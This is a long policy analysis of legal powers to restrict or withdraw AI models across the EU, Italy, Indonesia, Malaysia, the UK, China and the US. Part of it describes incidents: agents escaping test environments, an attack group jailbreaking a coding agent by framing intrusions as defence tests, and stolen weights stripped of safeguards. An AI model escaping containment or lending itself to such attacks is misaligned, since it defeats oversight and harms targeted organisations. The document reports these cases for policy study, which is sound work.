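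The rules on secret evidence are more useful as a model for other countries. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the file unredacted if they promise not to share the documents with their client. But they cannot see confidential information from national authorities, which would probably include intelligence about who is misusing a model. These rights also apply only after the Commission has sent its findings, so a provider could lose its model before anyone acting for it had seen the file.

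The EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The judges can change the amount of a fine, but they would review a withdrawal only for lawfulness. A lawsuit does not suspend the decision, so the company must request a suspension separately. The court's president can grant one within days in a very urgent case, but often takes longer. In November 2023 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged a Commission decision under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The president refused a suspension twelve weeks later. The court fast-tracked the case but still took eight months to rule against the company. Customers would struggle to sue, because they must show that a decision addressed to somebody else concerns them directly and individually.

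The EU sets stricter limits in the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Under that law, a national regulator can ask a judge to block a service whose persistent breach of the law causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening people's lives or safety. The block lasts four weeks, and the regulator needs the judge's permission to extend it. The regulator must first try its other powers, so the procedure is too slow for the first days of an emergency. In an AI law, it would work better as a second stage, after officials had restricted a model on their own authority.

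### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has so far requested information. It sent its first binding requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about safety, outside testing and monitoring, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

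Officials spoke more forcefully in September, after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

It is unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped model can do as much damage as one on sale, but it makes a developer's duties depend on whether its model escapes. The Act could have covered internal use directly, as California and New York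 do.

On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents but her officials had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

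In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission may be cautious partly because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Nobody has yet tested how the withdrawal power works under pressure.

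### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law to cut users off from ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

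The authority's president signed the order alone, as its rules allow in urgent cases, but the order would have lapsed unless the full board ratified it within about a month. OpenAI could have appealed to an Italian court but negotiated instead, and on 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

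The published conditions were probably the most valuable part of this procedure. OpenAI knew what it had to change, and outsiders could judge whether the demands were reasonable. The conditions were also easy to verify, because anyone can see whether a website has an age check, whereas officials who demand a better classifier have to test whether it works.

The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek. It asked for information on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The company had the same right of appeal as OpenAI, but no similar settlement followed.

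The order was also much less effective than Italy's order against a company that wanted to keep its European customers. Apple and Google stopped offering the app in their Italian app stores, but many people who had already installed it could still use it. Other companies could also run DeepSeek's main model, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

EU law now limits such orders more tightly when the company's main European office is in another member state, as OpenAI's is in Ireland. The regulator in that state normally takes the lead. Regulators in other member states can act alone only if the matter is urgent, and for no more than three months.

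### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that forbids online services from spreading prohibited content. Malaysia's communications regulator followed a day later under a 1998 communications law. The regulator had already sent notices to X and Grok's developer, xAI, and thought their replies relied too heavily on users to report abuse.

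Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February and said it would block Grok again if the violations returned. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and Indonesia's lasted 22, close to the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. X could have asked Malaysia's High Court or an Indonesian administrative court to review the blocks, but courts would probably have been too slow. Indonesia restricted the internet in Papua in August 2019, and a Jakarta court did not rule the measure unlawful until the following June.

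Both governments acted on harm that had already happened. The images were public, so X could not plausibly deny the problem, and anyone could check whether the new safeguards stopped it. This made a fast order much easier to justify than one based on a private demonstration of a jailbreak. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act over the same images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That was slower, but people who used Grok for harmless purposes kept their access.

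### The United Kingdom

British regulators usually need a court order to block users' access to a service. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order internet providers or app stores to block a service. Ofcom must show that the service is breaking its duties under the Act, and that lesser measures, such as cutting off its payments and advertising, would not prevent significant harm. The judge must also find the block proportionate to the risk.

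If waiting would be too dangerous, Ofcom can ask the court for an interim order. It has to show only that a breach is likely, and it can apply without telling the company. The order lasts until a date set by the court or until the court decides the full application, whichever comes first. An emergency therefore need not prevent a judge from reviewing the restriction. But the Act was written to protect people from illegal and harmful content, not for models that help hackers, and as passed it did not cover every chatbot. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

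The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would give ministers more discretion. It would let a minister give binding directions to organisations such as energy companies, hospitals and data centres if the minister considers the directions necessary for national security and proportionate. A minister could use this to order an energy company to stop using a model. The company could challenge the order only afterwards, through judicial review, and judges rarely second-guess national security assessments.

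In a catastrophe, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make emergency regulations. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and ministers must have good reason to think that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The Act's time limits are the strictest of any law discussed here. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Under the seven-day rule, the June order would have needed a vote by about 19 June. A government that controls the House of Commons would usually win such a vote, but it would have to defend its evidence in public.

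Ministers did not use this Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, preferring to pass new legislation. The conditions for using it may be too strict for most AI incidents to meet. If a country relied on it alone, officials would probably look for a power with looser conditions.

### China

China mostly controls access before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice the requirement works like a licence. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after getting approval.

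If a service later breaks the rules, officials can order the company to correct it, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. The grounds include endangering national security and undermining national unity, so officials can suspend a service over political speech as easily as over a dangerous ability.

A company can ask for administrative reconsideration, which normally takes up to 60 days, and then sue. The suspension usually stays in force meanwhile. If the regulator is a central government body, it reconsiders its own decision. If officials treat the matter as a data-security review, the law makes their decision final.

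China restricted the ride-hailing company Didi for about 18 months. In July 2021, regulators removed its app from Chinese app stores two days after announcing a security review. Didi accepted a fine of about 8 billion yuan a year later and could not sign up new users again until January 2023. A right to sue does little to protect a company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next product.

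### When another government controls the model

None of these laws would have helped a European hospital keep access to Fable 5 in June. The Commission can stop a company from selling a model in the EU, but these articles do not let it force an American company to keep supplying one. An EU withdrawal would also not affect users in Canada, whereas the American order cut off users worldwide because the US government had power over the provider and its servers.

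In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They note that the French president responded to the June order by warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Foreign businesses that had built the models into their work usually had no remedy under their contracts.

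The next order might hurt foreigners more. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can now tell Americans from everyone else, officials could bar foreigners without cutting off American customers. Such an order would be narrower, but American customers, who have the most influence in Washington, would no longer have a reason to complain.

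Woodward and Rogoyski compare the allies' position with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The EU is already seeking more technological independence, and the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7, describes record investment in AI infrastructure there. But a navigation satellite works for many years, while a frontier model can fall behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and think only a handful of states could keep up.

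They recommend cheaper protection, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computing power to run models, and open models as a reserve. The reserve would have been usable but weaker than the leading American models. In tests by the British and American AI institutes, the open Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so Kimi K3 may be closer to the versions that customers can buy. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing later models, though it could not take back copies that other countries already hold.

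Guarantees of access would be more credible if American law required officials to consider users in allied countries and to notify those countries' governments before or soon after issuing an order that restricts access. The notice could go to a partner such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which could test the claimed danger itself.

### The limits compared

| System | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Review |
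|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, withdrawal | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission | None | EU courts |
| EU AI Act, interim ban | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Commission | None stated | Commission, promptly, if it did not hear the provider first; EU courts |
| EU Digital Services Act | Persistent breach causing serious harm and involving a crime that threatens life or safety | Judge, at a regulator's request | Four weeks, renewable | A judge decides before the block |
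| Italy, privacy law | Breach of data-protection rules | Data-protection authority | Three months if another EU country's regulator leads; otherwise none fixed | Ordinary courts |
| Indonesia | Prohibited content | Communications ministry | None fixed | Administrative courts |
| Malaysia | Unlawful or offensive content | Communications regulator | None fixed | High Court |
| UK Online Safety Act, interim block | Likely breach and a risk of harm too serious to wait | Judge, at Ofcom's request | Set by the court | A judge decides before the block |
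| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | National security | Minister | None fixed | Judicial review |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage that existing law cannot meet in time | Ministers | 7 days without Parliament's approval; 30 days at most | Parliament and the courts |
| China | Breach of content or security rules | Regulators | None fixed | Reconsideration, then courts; none for data-security reviews |

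## Whether a limited order can be narrow and still work

Some legal limits make an order come too late or miss the danger, as officials who resist such limits fear. A limit weakens an order if it delays the start, leaves attackers another route to the dangerous function, or ends the order while the danger remains. Requiring a full hearing beforehand delays the start, and forbidding action until people have died delays it far more. But officials lose almost nothing by having to give written reasons, tell the developer what is wrong, or defend the order in court while it stays in force. They also lose little from an expiry date if they can renew the order by showing that the danger persists.

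Limits on scope are harder to judge. California's proposal calls for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, but in an emergency, officials can choose only among measures the provider can already apply.

### From one account to the whole model

A provider can restrict a hosted model in at least six ways, and each needs some preparation.

| Measure | What it can stop | What the provider must have ready |
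|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | Known attackers | Logs that link requests to accounts, and a way to spot the same person opening new ones |
| Slow the service | Bulk copying, and attacks that need many requests | Limits for each customer, however many accounts the customer has |
| Disable one ability | One kind of misuse, by anyone | A classifier or retrained model for that ability, tested for false alarms |
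| Admit verified users only | Anonymous misuse | Identity checks completed in advance |
| Return to an earlier version | Misuse that only the new model makes possible | The old version, and enough chips to run it for everyone |
| Shut the model down | All hosted use | Control over every server that runs the model, including those of cloud partners |

Slowing the service helps against attacks that need many requests. Suppose an intruder needs 5,000 requests to work through a company's network. At 1,000 requests an hour he finishes in five hours, but at 20 an hour he needs more than ten days, which gives the provider time to notice him. Slowing the service doesn't help if he needs only one answer, such as a working exploit for a hospital scanner.

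Disabling one ability is usually the best measure when the provider can do it. In June, Anthropic needed just over two weeks to train a classifier for the behaviour Amazon had reported. A cruder block would have been faster, but it would have had to refuse ordinary bug-fixing until the classifier was ready, because by Katie Moussouris's account the researchers had asked the model to fix code. Programmers would have lost much of what they paid for, but novelists and students could have kept using Fable 5.

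The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to make providers keep the ability to suspend accounts and shut a model down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring milder measures, such as the ability to disable a single function. Yet companies that host their own models can already shut them down, while they may lack the means to take the milder measures. The bill says an order must be proportionate, but if a provider cannot disable just one function, a full shutdown may be the mildest measure that works.

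Congress could require providers to have tools for restricting access more narrowly and to practise using them once a year. It could also reward preparation by requiring officials to use the mildest adequate measure that the provider has shown it can apply within hours. Few companies would bear the cost, because the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

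### Telling users apart

The June order was narrow on paper, barring only foreign nationals, but in practice it cut off everyone because Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans. Nationality is unusually hard to check online. A computer's location may show that a user is in Texas, but not that she is an Indian citizen, and a payment card proves little more. The export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a provider would also need immigration documents from some customers in the United States.

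Business accounts are even harder. A bank with 40,000 employees may send all their requests through one account, so the provider sees only the bank. The bank would have to check its own staff and vouch for them.

By late 2026 providers had some of the necessary tools. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before using some of its models in their own software. Anthropic's revised privacy policy let it collect data on nationality. Both companies had lists of vetted partners for their most capable cyber models. A provider could probably apply an order within hours to those partners and to individuals whose documents it had already checked.

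A provider that had checked only a fifth of its customers would have to cut off the other four fifths or let some foreigners keep access. An order should therefore state what the provider must do with users it cannot classify, because that choice may affect more people than belong to the category the order names.

Sorting customers by nationality also does little against most misuse, and sorting them by declared purpose does even less. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators got it to comply by presenting the work as a test of defences. A provider gets better protection by making customers prove who they are, and which networks they may test, before it unlocks a model's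 security functions. Someone could still steal a verified customer's log-in, but the provider would know which customer to contact.

These checks take time, so defenders need to know before an emergency how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports uncertainty about the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to the most advanced models. If an order exempts members of such a programme, a hospital cannot prepare for it without knowing how to join.

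### Hospitals, power companies and security teams

The harm from withdrawing a model depends on whether it helps people work or runs something itself. If a hospital uses a model to draft 300 discharge summaries a day, and each draft saves ten minutes, losing it adds 50 hours of staff work a day. That is expensive, but doctors can still write the summaries. A power company whose AI agents constantly adjust equipment may need hours to hand control back to its staff. Stopping the model without warning could cause the kind of blackout officials wanted to prevent.

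The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider critical infrastructure when he writes rules for providers, but not when he issues an emergency order. An order's proportionality would depend only on the incident. Congress could also make him weigh what patients or electricity customers would lose, and let named hospitals and utilities keep using the model for a few days with the dangerous function switched off. Each exempt account is another log-in that attackers could steal, but a provider can watch 300 exempt accounts far more closely than several million ordinary ones.

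Some security teams would also lose more than others. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, and a hospital's technicians can install updates and change default passwords without a frontier model. People who search widely used software for unknown flaws would lose more, because frontier models may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Many are volunteers who maintain open-source code and have no employer to vouch for them, so a list of trusted companies would leave them out.

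### Published, stolen and derived models

An order against a developer cannot switch off copies the developer does not control. Still, the FRONTIER Act is meant to extend an order beyond the original model and its developer. Under section 8 of the U.S. House text, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them.

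Federal courts use almost the same words in their injunctions, which do not bind people who act independently. A website operator who distributes the weights for the developer would probably have to stop after learning of the order, but a student who downloaded them last month could keep running the model on her own computer.

Unless it says otherwise, an order would also cover any model made by changing the restricted model's weights, for instance by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another model. This would stop the developer from selling the same model again under a new name. But the order would also cover a version retrained to remove the dangerous ability. That safer version would stay restricted until the Secretary lifts or changes the order, and he has 14 days to answer a request to do so. He could avoid this delay by exempting, in the original order, any version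 that passes a stated test.

A derived model is one trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The order would cover derived models developed after the developer received it. The clause applies to "any model", so it includes a small, cheap copy made by distillation, which would otherwise fall below the bill's computing threshold. The bill does not define "substantial part". Developers often use one model's answers to help train the next, so an order against one model could delay its successor even if the successor is safe.

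Officials could enforce these rules reasonably well against the original developer by inspecting its training records, but they would struggle to enforce them against anyone else. Two models that give similar answers may have a common origin, but the similarity does not show how much of their training came from each source. The order would not bind a rival that acted alone, and a laboratory in Beijing could ignore an American court.

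The AI Kill Switch Act covers even less. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, so it would not cover a company that only publishes weights. It would cover an American cloud company that hosted a Chinese model only if the company earned $500 million a year from that model. It may also exclude models that a developer has not yet offered to anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the July breach of Hugging Face involved a model OpenAI had not released.

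If somebody steals a model's weights, an order can do more harm than good. The thief can strip out the safeguards and run the model without the provider, so taking the hosted version offline would deprive defenders of the model without stopping the thief. Unless other attackers are misusing the hosted version, officials would do better to leave it running and help software makers repair the flaws it finds.

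### How much time an order buys

Even a perfectly enforced order keeps an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on a general index of abilities. Cyber tests from 2026 suggest a similar gap for one task. In April, it became public that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack. By late July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed what appears to be the same attack in one of ten attempts.

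An attacker who succeeds in one attempt out of ten can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March that a full attempt at a similar simulated attack costs about £65, so 20 attempts would cost about £1,300. Real networks with active defenders would be harder to break into than the simulated one.

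The gap is wider for the most difficult work. In a test on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing. The most capable closed models did so on about 20. Nobody can measure that lag in months until an open model catches up.

The lag starts at the closed model's launch, so an earlier order gains more time. If the lag is three months, an order issued three days after launch, as in June, could hold back the ability for almost the whole period. An order issued ten weeks after launch would gain about three weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, which is longer than the lag. The Secretary should therefore have to check whether a published model can now do the same thing before issuing or renewing a final order. The extra time also does little good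 unless someone uses it to fix the flaws attackers would exploit.

### Closing the other routes

Officials can get around all these limits if they can achieve the same result through another law or a telephone call. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave every other power in place. If Congress passed it as introduced, the Department of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident, while the Commerce Department could send another export letter the same day. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast, but in late November it was still in committee.

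The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause makes section 8 the only federal route for restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the clause, courts may not read any other law as authorising such a restriction unless that law expressly refers to section 8. The Commerce Department therefore could not argue that a general phrase in an export statute authorises one.

An exclusive procedure makes the government less effective only if it leaves some danger uncovered. Section 8 and the exclusivity clause both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a model below that threshold turned out to be dangerous, officials could still use export law against it, to the extent that law allows.

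Only developers can sue under the clause, so extending that right to affected customers would help. The clause may change. Rep. Trahan's office outlined a revised bill on 19 November but had not published the text a week later.

Requests need a separate rule. Section 8 would require the Secretary to report to Congress twice a year on his orders, but not on his requests. The law could require any official who asks a company to delay or limit a release to write down what he asked for, why, and what he said would happen if the company refused. Congress could receive this note within three days, and the public could see it once the danger had passed. The official could write it after making the request, so it would not slow anything down. US law already does something similar in formal agency hearings, where officials must put private messages about the merits of the case on the public record.

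### When a request becomes a threat

The First Amendment already limits some informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited soon after a list arrived to ask what the distributor had done about it. The distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the commission called its notices advice.

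In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook insurers' other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not act in a way that people could reasonably understand as threatening government action to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

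The official's power is the best evidence of coercion in GPT-5.6's staged release, given what had just happened to Anthropic. The public evidence on the other points is weaker. Mail.ru's *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*, a Russian summary of American press reports, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff about the request. It mentions no threat, and it quotes a White House official who said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Jeffrey Kessler's remark that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" came in July, after the request.

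A challenger would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. If officials were worried only about hacking, the claim would probably fail even if they had threatened OpenAI openly. The claim would be much stronger if they had demanded changes to the model's political answers. Even a successful claim might not bring compensation, because an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

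The test could matter more if officials choose who receives a model. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cited two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. Constantin (2026) relayed the same report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* and wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed government approval. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. CNBC's sources and the official were all anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

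The voluntary framework may also burden companies with more than a delay. According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion article that draws on Axios's reporting, companies must limit their own employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review. A judge might reasonably ask why a company would accept that limit if refusing carried no risk.

In *Bantam Books*, the publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to their distributor, because the commission's lists named their books. A company that officials had struck off a partner list by name could make a similar argument. It would have a good claim if it could show that officials had excluded it for its political views, but without a written record of their request, it might never find out that they had.

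Congress could also protect companies that refuse a request for reasons unrelated to speech. Some requests seem to leave companies a real choice. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly turned down the NSA's request to suspend their cryptography research, and no reprisal is publicly known. A statute could let officials make requests, and issue an order if they had the evidence for one, but forbid them to count a refusal as part of that evidence.
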